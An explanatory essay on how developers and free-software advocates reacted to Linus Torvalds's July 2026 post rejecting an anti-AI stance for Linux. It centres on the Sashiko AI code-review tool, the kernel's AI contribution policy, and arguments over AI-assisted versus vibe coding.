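# How developers and free-software advocates responded to Linus Torvalds's July 2026 post on AI in Linux

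## What Torvalds wrote and the dispute he was answering

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It controls the hardware and divides memory and processor time among programs. Thousands of people develop it in public, many as part of their jobs at technology companies. Linus Torvalds started it in 1991 and, as its top-level maintainer, still makes the final decision on what goes in. On 14 July 2026 he wrote to one of the project's mailing lists that Linux is "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who had a problem with that could fork the kernel (copy its code and develop it separately) or walk away.

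Torvalds's post was a reply in an argument that had started over a small question about email, which was whether an AI system's comments on a proposed kernel change should go straight to the person who wrote the change or whether a human should check them first. By "AI", Torvalds and most of the people who answered him meant large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and code to produce and analyse both. Developers, bloggers and free-software advocates argued over the post through July and August, mostly as a verdict on AI in general, and much of the post does read that way.

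### How a change gets into the kernel

A contributor who wants to fix a bug writes a patch, the set of lines to add and remove, and emails it to a mailing list. The kernel has many lists because it consists of subsystems (such as the ext4 filesystem or the media drivers for cameras and video capture), each with its own maintainers and habits. Anyone who reads the list may reply. Reviewers usually quote the lines they object to and comment underneath, and the contributor then either defends the lines or corrects them and sends a new version. This can take several rounds. Verkuil's *Multicommitters model documentation* (2026), a three-part patch set on who does what in the media subsystem, had reached its seventh version by the end of January.

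A reviewer with no remaining objections can add a "Reviewed-by" line, a formal statement under their name that they have examined the patch and think it fit to include. The maintainer then applies the patch to their own copy of the kernel and later asks the next maintainer up, and eventually Torvalds, to merge the collected changes.

Kernel developers have deliberately kept email. Steven Rostedt, a long-standing maintainer, argued in *Re: RFE: use patchwork to submit a patch* (2019) that a project that wants people to send in fixes should keep an emailed patch as "the lowest bar for entry". But patches can get lost on a busy list, so several subsystems use Patchwork, a web-based tracker that collects the patches from a list and records what has become of each. The media subsystem runs its own copy (Chehab, 2019). An earlier draft of Verkuil's document defined a media maintainer partly by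 access to Patchwork, along with responsibility for deciding when a patch in some area is ready to merge. Connecting a reviewing tool to Patchwork would presumably show its findings to the people who make that decision.

### What Sashiko does and who pays for it

The reviewing tool was Sashiko, an open-source system that Google engineers started. The project's page, *About Sashiko*, compares it to a team of specialised reviewers. It monitors the public mailing lists for proposed changes and reviews each one in several stages. These range from the change's overall design and security to its handling of resources and concurrency (the faults that appear when several pieces of code run at once). The prompts that instruct the model began as a public collection by another kernel developer, Chris Mason, with some general prompts and some specific to one subsystem.

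Roman Gushchin, one of Sashiko's creators, introduced it to kernel developers in March 2026. Gushchin (2026) wrote in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* that it was then using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to review every patch sent to the main kernel list and several other lists. He thanked Google, his employer, for the computing power. One developer replied that it was the first free web service of its kind they knew of. They had not felt ready to run such tools themselves and had been waiting for somebody to share the results.

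Google was still paying to run the public service and for the models behind it in the summer, according to a Russian news post on linux.org.ru by unclestephen (2026), *Линус Торвальдс предложил противникам использования ИИ форкнуть Linux или уйти* ("Linus Torvalds suggested that opponents of AI fork Linux or leave"). The post also reports that the developers have handed Sashiko's code to the Linux Foundation, the industry-funded body that employs Torvalds, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may therefore inspect and change the program that organises the review, but the model named in March, which does the reading, belongs to one company.

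Sashiko reviews everything sent to the lists it covers, whether or not a patch's author agrees, but emailing those reviews is a separate step. In a further reply under *Introduce Sashiko*, Gushchin promised not to turn on public emails without a consensus among the subsystem's maintainers. He was considering options including emailing only the findings about severe bugs, such as memory corruption, or sending every finding to the patch's author and copying in the maintainers only for serious concerns.

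Two months later, the rule was still that subsystems opt in. In *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026), a Sashiko developer wrote that maintainers had requested every email setting then in use and that he had imposed none himself. The person he was answering pointed out that some subsystems have the reviews sent to their mailing lists, so everyone who follows those lists receives them, including people who never asked for them.

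That exchange was part of a long and bad-tempered thread. Kozlowski (2026) had opened it on 16 May with *Stop false review statements*, after Sashiko sent an email containing a reviewer's formal statement. He argued that only a human can make such a statement and that a bot that adds one is faking it. He also complained about false positives, reported bugs that turn out not to be bugs. An ext4 developer, quoted by media subsystem developer Laurent Pinchart in *Re: Stop false review statements*, was much more positive and found the reviews useful enough to want them on the ext4 list. For reviewing, this developer saw no difference between Sashiko and the closed-source tools that kernel developers already used, such as the commercial code scanner Coverity, and thought each subsystem should decide for itself.

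The flash memory maintainers on the linux-mtd list were weighing the same choice at the start of July. Walle (2026), in *Sashiko to track linux-mtd*, preferred to have Sashiko write only to the maintainers, who would pass on the good comments. He feared that contributors would otherwise spend effort answering useless or wrong suggestions, though he did not insist. On 17 July Raynal (2026), in *Sashiko to track linux-mtd*, filed the request to enable the tool there as an experiment, which the list could reconsider at any time. Walle had treated his suggestion as a practical matter of who should read the comments, but when Pinchart asked for nearly the same thing on another list two weeks later, the result was a dispute about whether Linux is against AI.

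### The thread on linux-media

The July thread began with a proposal to connect Patchwork to Sashiko. Pinchart objected to one part of it. According to unclestephen's account, he asked that no one forward Sashiko's comments to patch authors until a human had checked them. He expected maintainers who wanted to use the reviews "to triage and verify them first before bothering authors". Otherwise, people who had only sent in a patch would have to sort out the false positives.

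In support he cited recommendations from the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a US charity that supports free-software projects. Free software is software that users may run, study, change and share, and its advocates value this as a matter of freedom. "Open source" refers to much the same licensing practice, but its supporters usually defend it by arguing that it produces better software. This old difference in emphasis reappears in Torvalds's reply.

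Gushchin answered that requiring a manual check of every message would make it practically impossible for Sashiko to serve its main purpose, helping overloaded maintainers. This is a serious objection, because maintainers are already short of time and under Pinchart's rule they would have to read each finding before it could help anyone. Pinchart's position is serious too, because somebody has to sort the findings, and if maintainers don't, the patch's author must. The author knows the patch best, but may be a newcomer who cannot easily tell a wrong comment from a right one and hesitates to contradict what looks like an official review. Which arrangement wastes less time depends largely on how often Sashiko is wrong.

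Gushchin also described the SFC's recommendations as broadly negative towards LLMs, and suggested that the project decide separately whether Linux took the same position. Some outside readers of the thread thought he had called Pinchart's request for triage "very anti-LLM", and found that absurd. According to unclestephen, the label referred to the SFC's document, which seems more likely.

Gushchin's description of an anti-LLM manifesto is contestable even for the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC). Its announcement presented the recommendations as practical help both for contributors who reject these systems and for those who use them, by choice or because an employer requires it. The description has some basis, since the SFC said it aimed to minimise damage from proprietary systems. But a reply beneath the announcement criticised the charity for taking a "both sides approach", which suggests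 that the commenter didn't see the recommendations as anti-LLM.

Gushchin had asked a question that a top-level maintainer could answer in a line. Torvalds did so at 20:06 Pacific time on 14 July, which was 03:06 UTC on 15 July, so accounts of the post give both dates.

### The post, claim by claim

His message opens with "And no, that's not the position of the Linux kernel," referring to the position Gushchin had attributed to the SFC. Many people never saw this line. The extract that the developer and blogger Simon Willison posted on 16 July starts with the next sentence, where Torvalds grants that some people really dislike AI (Willison, 2026). Without the first line, the post looks like an unprompted declaration.

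Torvalds then wrote that this was an area where he was "willing to absolutely put my foot down as the top-level maintainer". He does not often need to assert that authority, because the maintainers of each subsystem usually decide. He ruled out a project-wide stance against AI, but his post did not take away the subsystem maintainers' decision on Sashiko's emails, which had been theirs up to then.

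Torvalds next invites objectors to fork the kernel or leave, before he makes any argument. He calls forking "the open-source thing" to do. The kernel's licence, GPLv2, lets anyone modify and redistribute the code, provided they share the source of any modified versions they distribute. Objectors clearly have the legal right to fork, but they may not be able to maintain their own kernel in practice.

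He then wrote that AI is "a tool, just like other tools we use", and a clearly useful one, though he allowed that its usefulness might not have been so clear a year earlier. He separated this from other questions, including what the economics of AI will look like in the end, which he regarded as open. His claim is therefore narrower than an endorsement of the AI industry, but he made it very firmly, adding that "anybody who doubts that clearly hasn't actually used it". That remark attributes doubts to inexperience without offering evidence that the tools work.

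Torvalds did admit that AI can be "a somewhat painful tool", both because it makes work for maintainers and because "it keeps finding embarrassing bugs". The first complaint is close to Pinchart's concern and is the nearest the post comes to the original subject. The second also credits AI with being useful. Torvalds's answer was to make sure that LLM tools help maintainers "instead of just causing them pain", and he mocked the alternative as sticking one's head in the sand and singing loudly so as not to hear.

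But Pinchart wanted maintainers to do some extra work so that contributors would not have to deal with unchecked reports, and Torvalds's post does not mention contributors' time. One could read his remark about helping maintainers as siding with Gushchin, since triage takes effort from maintainers, or equally as a demand that Sashiko make fewer mistakes before it emails anyone. Torvalds answered Gushchin's question about the project's attitude but left open Pinchart's question about who should check the findings.

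Torvalds wrote "We're not forcing anybody to use it" and, in the same sentence, promised to "very loudly ignore people who try to argue against other people from using it". In Unclestephen's Russian version, he promises to ignore those who try to *forbid* others to use AI. The English covers anyone who argues against its use, a much larger group that includes people trying to persuade a colleague on ethical grounds. Torvalds may have meant only those who want to forbid AI and worded it loosely. If he meant it literally, developers can choose whether to use AI, but he will not listen to arguments against using it.

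It is also unclear what "use" covers. A developer who writes all their code without AI may still receive a Sashiko review of it if the subsystem has opted in. Nobody has forced that developer to run an LLM, but someone else chose the tool that reviews their code. Pinchart's request concerned developers in this position.

Torvalds replied to the complaint that AI makes mistakes by writing that "it's not like natural intelligence is always all that great either". This is a fair answer to someone who rejects the tools because they are imperfect, since human reviewers miss bugs all the time. It is a weaker answer to a complaint about volume, because no human reviewer comments on every patch on several lists, and people learn to discount a human reviewer who is often wrong.

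In the last part of the post, Torvalds wrote that the kernel project "has been and will continue to be about the technology". He called the social side of open source important and often very motivating, but a side benefit. He said Linux is not a "social warrior" project and that kernel developers do open source "because it results in better technology, not because of religious reasons". He added that they decide primarily on technical merit, "not fear of new tools".

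Here Torvalds took the open-source side in its old division with free software, while his opponent, the SFC, is on the free-software side. The word "primarily" leaves some room for other considerations. His contrast with fear leaves less, because it allows for only two motives, and Pinchart's is neither. Pinchart's worry about contributors' time is practical, and on most views of how a project keeps its contributors, it also bears on technical quality.

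At least one outside reader learned from a 15 July message in the thread that the subject was a reviewing tool, not AI-written code. The message's identifier points to Rostedt's machine. On 16 July Giacomo Tesio replied that the Linux Foundation's members include companies with large financial stakes in AI, and that Torvalds was serving his employers' interests. One reader also said that Torvalds had compared the objectors to vegans. The 14 July post, which people were quoting that week, contains no such comparison, so if he made it, he did so in a later message.

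### AI that reviews and AI that writes

The dispute on linux-media concerned AI that comments on other people's code, though the kernel already had a policy on AI that writes code. In August 2025, *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reported that developers were holding several discussions about how such tools fitted into their work, as companies pushed employees to use them. Corbet noted that there had not yet been a flood of "vibe-coded" patches, which people have an AI write without closely reading the result.

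The April 2026 policy permits AI assistance but makes a person responsible for the code. As unclestephen summarises it, a developer who submits AI-generated code must review it personally, make sure it complies with GPLv2, and add a "Signed-off-by" line in their own name. Every kernel patch carries this line, which certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that the contributor has the right to submit the code. An AI agent may not add it. The policy also recommends an "Assisted-by" line to disclose the tool's role. On 1 July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner posted a patch to simplify the attribution rules, and developers were discussing it three weeks later.

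Pinchart's request looks less radical next to this policy than the reaction to it suggests. A developer may not send an AI's code to a maintainer without checking it first, and he wanted maintainers to give the AI's review comments a similar check before an author had to deal with them. There are still decent reasons to treat the two differently. Bad code that slips through ends up on people's machines, whereas a bad review comment takes up some of an author's time and perhaps patience. The author also reads the comment before acting on it, so a human does check it, though later than Pinchart wanted. And kernel developers had long accepted reports from automatic tools, as the ext4 developer pointed out in May.

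Copyright is another difference between using LLMs to review code and using them to write text. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, Tso (2026) told the list in April 2026 that the project could safely ignore copyright when it asks LLMs to review code. The copyright status of LLM-generated text that a developer pastes into the kernel's documentation is not well defined. According to Tso, the European Commission holds that copyright does not cover machine output, though a human's later changes may bring the combined work under copyright. A Sashiko comment about a missing lock does not raise these issues as long as the author writes the fix.

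Press coverage often conflated the two uses. Ars Technica's *Linus Torvalds to critics of AI coding in Linux* (2026) opened by dividing developers who use AI coding tools from "anti-AI absolutists" who want no LLM-generated code near their projects. TechSpot's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics to fork Linux or walk away* described the thread as a discussion about "anti-LLM feelings" and listed "vibe coding" among its keywords. Pinchart, who had asked for a human check on a bot's emails, fits neither description. Other reports were more accurate. In *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, Ferreira (2026) mentioned code review in the headline and identified Sashiko as what set off the dispute.

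The journalists' mistake is partly understandable, because Torvalds wrote about "AI" and "LLM tools" without limiting himself to review, and his statement that Linux is not an anti-AI project plainly applies to authorship too. Several of the objections that followed, such as those about dependence on a few large companies, apply to both review and authorship. But evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other, since a model may be good at spotting a missing check in someone else's patch and still write patches that waste reviewers' time.

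## The case that Torvalds is right: judge AI by its results

Torvalds's supporters have their best case on AI code review, where the thread began. They argue that developers should judge a tool by what it does to the code, and that AI review finds real bugs that people missed. Attackers will use AI to search the kernel whatever its developers decide, and they may be the first to find any bugs left in place. Nobody has to use AI personally, so on this view, a developer who opposes colleagues' use of it gains nothing and makes the kernel less secure.

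Theo Browne, a developer who makes videos about programming, came close to saying that AI should be judged by its results, though no supporter used quite those words. He called his video on the dispute "Linus is so based for this" ("based" is slang for admirably unapologetic). A written summary of the video, *Linus Torvalds defends AI code review in the Linux kernel*, sets out his reasoning.

### Bugs that reviewers missed

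Browne thinks that AI tools for reviewing code and finding bugs went from "slop", a common insult for careless AI output, to real usefulness within a few months. His main evidence is a test in which Sashiko's developers measured how many known bugs their system could find. They used the latest 1,000 corrections with a "Fixes" tag, which kernel developers often add to name the earlier change that introduced a bug. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system found about 53.6% of the bugs. On the kernel community's social network, irogers, a developer who helped the team, quoted their announcement. It described the set as "completely unfiltered", meaning that the team had not picked out the easy cases.

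A score of just over half is better than it sounds, because every bug in the set had already got past the reviewers of the original changes and reached the kernel. A second reviewer that catches half of what the first ones missed is well worth having, at least if it does not also raise too many false alarms.

Supporters also argue that AI finds kinds of bugs that people struggle to see. On one discussion forum, a critic called LLMs damage control for the kernel's reliance on C, which leaves programmers to manage memory safely themselves, and preferred Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. A supporter replied that some of the subtlest kernel bugs have nothing to do with memory. They arise when two subsystems, written by different people for different purposes, interact in a way neither author expected. The supporter argued that no one can keep millions of lines in their head,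 but an LLM can follow a call from one subsystem into another and detect that the caller breaks the function's assumptions. The commenter gave no example from the kernel, but the explanation of where human reviewers struggle is convincing because each subsystem's maintainers mostly read their own part of the code.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, is a better witness than either of them because he has to deal with AI-generated security reports. Browne cites his remark in March that these reports "went from junk to legit overnight". Kroah-Hartman could not say why, but Browne guesses that developers had adopted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model late in 2025 and needed a few months to build good tools around it.

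Even a leading critic of the post accepts some of this. In *AI in Linux*, DeVault (2026) is willing to believe that Sashiko's reviews provide "a lot of good insights", but objects to the harm AI does to people outside the project.

But judging AI by its results does not always favour it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, ended its paid bug-reporting programme in early 2026. According to *Torvalds on AI* (Savio, 2026), a blog post that largely agrees with Torvalds, the share of reports that turned out to be real had fallen to about one in twenty, and curl had a security team of seven to read them. Browne acknowledges that small projects suffer more than the kernel, which has far more people to check reports. The same tools can therefore help one project and overwhelm another, and a supporter who judges AI by its results should accept both results.

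### Attackers and the 432 vulnerabilities

One forum commenter pointed out that people trying to break into the kernel do not avoid LLMs on principle, and that a project which refused everything an LLM had touched would have to refuse bug reports too. Browne describes an arms race in which defenders must use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. To show the scale, he says that the kernel had 432 CVEs (numbered public records of security flaws) in a single day.

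The number comes from *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list in which Schaumann (2026) counted the records that the kernel project published between the morning of 19 July and the afternoon of 20 July. That is a little over 31 hours, so Browne's "single day" is only slightly off. But nobody had found 432 flaws in that time. Kroah-Hartman explained the next day, in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, that the entries had been waiting in a review queue for weeks. Six straight weeks of conferences and holidays had put him behind, and he had then spent part of a weekend working on the queue.

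The total also doesn't measure what AI contributed. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Team Publishes 432 CVEs In Two Days* traces the AI explanation to speculation on social media by the team behind the Linux site nixCraft. Kernel developers also assign CVEs liberally. David A. Wheeler, who works for the Linux Foundation but was speaking for himself, wrote in a reply to Schaumann that when the developers can't tell whether a bug is a vulnerability, they assume it is. Kroah-Hartman estimated that a normal system uses the code affected by about 10% of kernel CVEs. At that rate, about 40 of the 432 would apply to any one system.

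Browne could have made a much stronger case for an arms race by quoting the rest of the thread instead of relying on one weekend's output of paperwork. Kroah-Hartman wrote that the number of flaws found by LLMs was still rising and that it would take at least 18 months to "dig ourselves out of this mess". Wheeler observed that AI is becoming very good at turning minor bugs into usable vulnerabilities, which makes it riskier to leave minor bugs unfixed.

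Finding a bug is also not enough, because the fix protects nobody until they install it. Kroah-Hartman insisted throughout that people keep their systems updated. Schaumann, a systems administrator, had already said in the thread's opening message that he would love to update every machine weekly but kept running into practical obstacles. Meanwhile, a published fix shows attackers where the hole was. AI review of new patches avoids some of this trouble because it can catch a bug before the kernel ships with it. That seems to me the strongest security argument for a tool like Sashiko.

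This is an argument against banning AI review, but Pinchart's original request was more modest. If the project had adopted it, Sashiko would have kept searching and maintainers would still have seen the findings. The harm to security would have been limited to any delay or neglect caused by making maintainers check the findings first.

### A personal choice

Supporters combine the security argument with an appeal to tolerance. One forum commenter wrote, "If you don't want to use AI, then don't." Torvalds made the same point later in the thread. According to the summary of Browne's video, Pinchart had written that there is no ethical justification for using generative AI in free and open-source development. Torvalds answered that the discussion probably ended there, and compared opposition to AI with vegetarianism, a legitimate personal choice that does not bind anyone else. This is presumably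 the comparison that readers remembered as being about vegans.

The comparison to vegetarians, who can avoid meat without closing the restaurant, explains why supporters think an objector gains nothing by opposing other people's use of AI. It works less well if contributors must answer an AI's review to get a patch accepted, or if objectors worry about harm to people outside the project. In either case, avoiding AI themselves does not get objectors what they want.

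### From "90 percent marketing" to July 2026

Supporters give Torvalds's opinion extra weight because he used to sound like a sceptic. It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It* traces his statements from December 2023 and concludes approvingly that he "kept updating his opinion" in public. His praise for AI is stronger evidence than an enthusiast's would be, because he presumably saw something that changed his mind.

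The best-known evidence of Torvalds's scepticism dates from October 2024, when he told an interviewer in Vienna that AI was 90% marketing and 10% reality. In the same interview, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds reckons AI is '90% marketing and 10% reality'* (2024), he also called AI "really interesting", said he thought it would change the world, and predicted that its everyday uses would be clear in five years. He hated the hype and planned to ignore AI for the time being.

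Torvalds had never dismissed using AI to find bugs, the use now in dispute. In December 2023 he was already hoping for tools that would point out the "obvious stupid bugs" he kept seeing. It's FOSS describes his appearance in Seattle the following April as close to mockery and says he joked that an AI model might replace him. But *Linus and Dirk chat about AI, XZ, hardware, and more* (Brockmeier, 2024), a report on the event for the kernel news site LWN, attributes that suggestion to the interviewer, Dirk Hohndel. Torvalds jokingly answered "Finally!" In the same conversation, he was optimistic that AI would make kernel bugs easier to catch.

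His view of AI that writes code changed more. It's FOSS reports that in November 2025 he was "fairly positive" about vibe coding for people learning to program, but not for anything that mattered. In January he used it on a hobby project, an audio effects program. He knew little Python, so he had Google's Antigravity tool write the part that displayed the sound. In a passage that Willison posted at the time, Torvalds said he had "cut out the middle-man -- me".

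The clearest case of Torvalds following the evidence came in May. *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports him saying that the kernel had made smooth, steady progress for about 20 years, but "about half a year ago, things changed". The last two releases had each contained about 20% more commits (accepted changes) than had been normal for many years. Torvalds first suspected that companies were hurrying to get their code into version 7.0, as they had with 6.0. He later attributed the increase to AI tools, which he said "actually got good enough for a lot of people", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel Bugs*. He called the bugs they found "short-term pain" with long-term benefits.

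Torvalds was also critical of some AI-assisted work. That same month, he complained about a release candidate (a test version of the next kernel) full of pointless changes, many of them trivial fixes from AI-assisted bug hunts, and promised to be "a bit more hardnosed" about accepting them.

At a conference in Mumbai in July, Torvalds withdrew his earlier estimate that AI might make programmers ten times as productive. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on AI, Junk Patches, Humans, and Godzilla* (2026) reports that he called the figure "not scientific" and said, in cruder terms, that he had made it up. He hoped that AI now created more productivity than it took away. Until early 2026, he said, the kernel had received more junk than useful code from LLMs.

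"Hopefully" is much less certain than his mailing-list post of the same month, which treated the usefulness of AI as settled. The two statements are compatible if he meant that AI is plainly useful for some jobs but its net effect on productivity remains uncertain. His other remarks in Mumbai suggest that he did. He thought the kernel "much better off with LLMs finding bugs", however embarrassing, but described many AI-written patches as band-aids that fix one instance and leave the same kind of bug elsewhere. He said that, in his experience, LLMs had not been good enough for fixes at kernel level.

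He also said that having an LLM write a bug report and submitting it without following up was not enough. He wanted a suggested patch and a human who had run the tool and would discuss the result. Pinchart had asked for something similar on behalf of patch authors.

Torvalds therefore changed his mind because of evidence, but that evidence was mostly his own experience and the work that reached him. Few people see more kernel bugs than he does, so this is strong evidence about whether AI finds real ones, but it is much weaker support for any general figure about productivity, as he admitted.

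Torvalds gave another example in August, when he fixed a bug in an Intel graphics driver that made the login screen restart endlessly. According to It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*, the work took 24 debugging patches and 18 reboots, and ended in one corrected line, where the code rounded a number up instead of down. Torvalds wrote that an AI had "enormously helped" with the grunt work. In the message Willison quoted, he added that it had declared the problem unsolvable several times and had carried on only because he pushed. This is a good result for the tool, but its user knew when to ignore it.

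### Compilers and other ordinary tools

Torvalds had also compared AI to other programming tools before he called it "a tool, just like other tools we use." In his May keynote, he said it made him angry to hear people boast that AI wrote 99% of their code, because compilers had always written 100% of it. A compiler translates the code a programmer writes into instructions the processor can run. Savio expands on this point, saying that programmers have generated code with tools for decades and that the percentage has never shown whether they understood the result. Torvalds roughly estimated that compilers had made programmers 1,000 times as productive, compared with the tenfold gain he was then still crediting to AI.

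This is a very good answer to boasting. It is less convincing as a reason to treat LLMs like any other tool, because programmers can take more for granted about a compiler. A compiler follows the defined rules of a language, and the same version with the same settings and input should produce the same program every time. If it makes a mistake, someone can reproduce the mistake and fix it for everyone. That is why kernel developers can review the source code without also reviewing the compiler's output.

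LLMs offer no such assurance. According to the summary of Browne's video, Sashiko's own documentation warns that the tool's output is probabilistic and that a second run may not produce the same findings. Schaumann had the same worry about asking an LLM which of the 432 CVEs to deal with first, since getting a dozen one day and another 25 the next would not have helped him much. Savio also concedes that the model is "a stochastic text generator" and concludes that the human effort of checking is now the scarce resource. An LLM removes some work, as a compiler did, but it also creates the new job of inspecting its output.

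This reply weakens the case for AI-written code more than the case for AI review. A reviewer can be useful without being consistent, as human reviewers are. If one run finds a real bug and the next run misses it, the developers still know about the bug. The ext4 developer drew a better comparison in May, between Sashiko and automatic code scanners.

Ted Ts'o offers a closer precedent in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026), where he points out that developers have used neural networks since as early as 2018 to pick out bug fixes for the kernel's long-term releases. He says anyone who wanted a kernel that no AI-assisted tool had touched would have to go back to the version in Debian 8, a Linux distribution from 2015. His example shows that kernel developers had already used one fallible kind of AI without a crisis. It does not show that LLMs are equally harmless, since a program that sorts existing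 fixes neither writes code nor sends comments to contributors.

Some critics reject the comparison for a different reason. In January the Oracle kernel engineer Lorenzo Stoakes said that calling LLMs "just another tool" meant treating the kernel as immune to the harm they do elsewhere, according to PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop*. Torvalds replied that Stoakes's position was "the silly one". It's FOSS explains that he thinks people who send in careless AI patches will not label them, so documentation aimed at them would achieve nothing. That is a sensible answer on enforcement, but it doesn't address Stoakes's moral point.

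### Endorsement and circulation

The post also spread through people who didn't argue for it. The day after Willison posted his extract, John Gruber published the same passage as Daring Fireball's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), using the line about AI being a tool as his headline. Neither added any comment. They may well have agreed with Torvalds, but quoting a striking statement by a famous programmer is not evidence that they did. Both extracts also stop just before he admits that AI can be painful for maintainers, so their readers saw a more one-sided version of the post.

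Browne and It's FOSS did endorse it, and many ordinary readers did too, with reservations. In one large forum thread, a comment calling Torvalds's position broadly reasonable received 179 votes in favour and 8 against. The comment also listed six objections to AI tools, including the centralisation of power and the load that bad submissions put on maintainers.

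## Ray Myers's essay and other mixed responses

Some people thought Torvalds had made the right decision for the kernel even though they disliked AI or distrusted its most enthusiastic users. One forum commenter who disliked LLMs compared the kernel to a restaurant that tries to buy all its food ethically. The closest it could get is to go vegan, the commenter wrote, and even then somebody may have suffered to produce the fertiliser. The commenter advised shaming people for slop but admitting that many developers find LLMs very helpful. This is a good argument against demanding purity, but a weaker defence of any particular tool, because a restaurant that can't buy everything ethically can still drop its worst supplier.

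Ray Myers, who wrote an essay on the dispute called "Why Linus is Right and AI is Wrong", is probably the software engineer of that name who specialises in old code and publishes on the YouTube channel Craft vs Cruft. That engineer had already criticised AI coding agents in *AI hates legacy code* (November 2025), writing that they do wonders with prototypes and demos but produce results ranging from frustrating to catastrophic on old business systems. The kernel is also an old system, but the article dates from about when Torvalds thinks the tools began to improve.

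The blogger Christian Cleberg responded on 16 July with *Re: Quoting Linus Torvalds*, in which he called the backlash against Torvalds predictable and the real debate "far more nuanced than that". He was answering the extract that Willison had posted, which doesn't mention Sashiko, patch authors or who should check a bot's comments. Several forum commenters tried to add nuance by drawing their own distinctions.

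### Assisted coding and vibe coding

One commenter who agreed with Torvalds wished everyone would say which kind of AI programming they meant. In AI-assisted work, the programmer uses the LLM like Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site from which programmers have long copied code, and checks every line before using it. The commenter thought this could make someone a better programmer. In vibe coding, people let the LLM take over and trust output they can't check. The commenter had watched people with no idea what they were doing try to build a web service this way for easy money.

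The same commenter didn't know what an "anti-AI" stance would mean in practice. It could rule out only work produced entirely by AI, or it could rule out any help from AI. Torvalds didn't specify in his post which rule he was rejecting, and a project could easily adopt the first without the second.

A commenter who posts as ☆ Yσɠƚԋσʂ ☆ replied to someone who had estimated that checking the LLM's output was about 10% of the work. ☆ Yσɠƚԋσʂ ☆ thought it was more than that, but still found that the following method saved a lot of time. The commenter first writes a step-by-step plan in which each step has a clear and limited result. As the LLM works through the plan, the commenter saves each step as a separate change, reads the changed lines and tests whether the new function works. Each change is small enough to read properly, and the commenter already knows what it is for. Kernel maintainers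 similarly expect human contributors to split large changes into a series of small patches.

Another forum user asked whether a harder case counts as AI-assisted coding or vibe coding. In it, a developer writes a file of instructions, starts some AI agents (LLM systems that carry out a task over many steps) and points them at a reported problem. The agents produce a finished change that touches many files. The developer looks it over, thinks it seems fine and merges it.

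This case could pass as assisted coding under the first commenter's definition, which asked for every line to be "modified/reviewed/approved". But those words cover very different amounts of work, since a developer can approve a change with one click but has to understand what it does to review it. If the developer only skimmed the files, this is much closer to vibe coding, because they are trusting the output without checking it, even if they have the skill to do so.

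A more useful test is whether the developer could explain why the change is correct and answer a reviewer's questions about it. Torvalds asked for something like this in Mumbai, when he said he wanted a human who would discuss an AI's bug report. A skim may be enough to pass this test for a spelling correction, but not for a change to how the kernel locks shared data. So the distinction still holds despite the forum user's case, but it is a matter of degree and depends on the change.

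It is also hard for anyone else to apply, because a maintainer who receives a patch can't see how carefully its author read it. The kernel's "Assisted-by" tag doesn't show this either, and it covers both patches that an LLM wrote and patches that an LLM only helped with. DeVault counted just over 1,200 accepted changes with the tag between September 2025 and late July 2026.

Even careful code review may catch fewer bugs than people hope. In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph argues that review is a social process for sharing knowledge and encouragement among colleagues, and that its job is not to find bugs. An LLM gets nothing from that process. For LLM-written code, he recommends strengthening the automatic checks so that the agent's own run fails if it repeats the same kind of mistake.

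Human reviewers had missed every bug in Sashiko's test, which gives Glyph some support. But the test included only missed bugs, so it can't show how many bugs reviewers catch. Glyph's remedy also suits some software better than the kernel, because a kernel fault may appear only on particular hardware. Kernel developers would be unwise to give up careful reading, but "I reviewed it" is a weaker guarantee than the first commenter assumes in drawing the distinction.

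Programmers at a retreat on the future of software development, held by the consultancy Thoughtworks, also concluded that verification has replaced code generation as the bottleneck. This is the first of the main findings that Fowler (2026) lists in *Fragments*. Another is that organisations face "a real apprenticeship crisis", which would make the bottleneck worse if it left fewer people able to read code well. These findings are participants' conclusions, not measurements, but they fit what kernel maintainers report about their own workload.

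Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, distinguishes vibe coding from what he calls "automatic programming" by the programmer's role. He welcomes vibe coding as a way for people without technical skills to help build their own tools. In automatic programming, an expert takes the role of Torvalds and the agents act as subsystem maintainers.

This comparison is awkward for anyone who insists on reading every line, because Torvalds merges far too many lines to read them all. But he relies on maintainers whose work he has known for years, who have usually examined the patches themselves and who must answer for their mistakes. If an expert's agents write the code and nobody else reads it, the expert is in Torvalds's position without the people who make it safe. The comparison works better where the agent's code goes through other checks before it becomes part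 of the finished program.

A mistake in Torvalds's vibe-coded audio program would have done him very little harm, and on the Intel graphics driver he knew enough to overrule the AI when it gave up. Several forum commenters made a related point, that a professional can probably tell when an AI's answer is wrong but a novice can't. The risk depends on what the user knows and how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how much of the code came from an LLM.

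### Whether careless contributors would take the post as permission

The commenter who separated the two kinds of AI programming still worried that vibe coders might seize on Torvalds's post "because the Linux Jesus said so". Someone else replied that the post probably wouldn't change much in practice, since vibe coders already seemed to feel justified.

Decent evidence supports that reply. According to PC Gamer, Stoakes was already reporting an increase in LLM slop in January. By Torvalds's own account in Mumbai, the junk was also arriving months before his post. Torvalds argued in January that careless contributors would ignore documentation aimed at them. If he was right, they presumably don't need encouragement from a mailing-list post.

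But this only shows that the post didn't start the problem. The post could still have made it worse, and finding out would require comparing the number of careless patches before and after 14 July. Readers who saw only Willison's extract may also have found the post more encouraging than it was, since they missed Torvalds's remarks about the pain AI causes maintainers.

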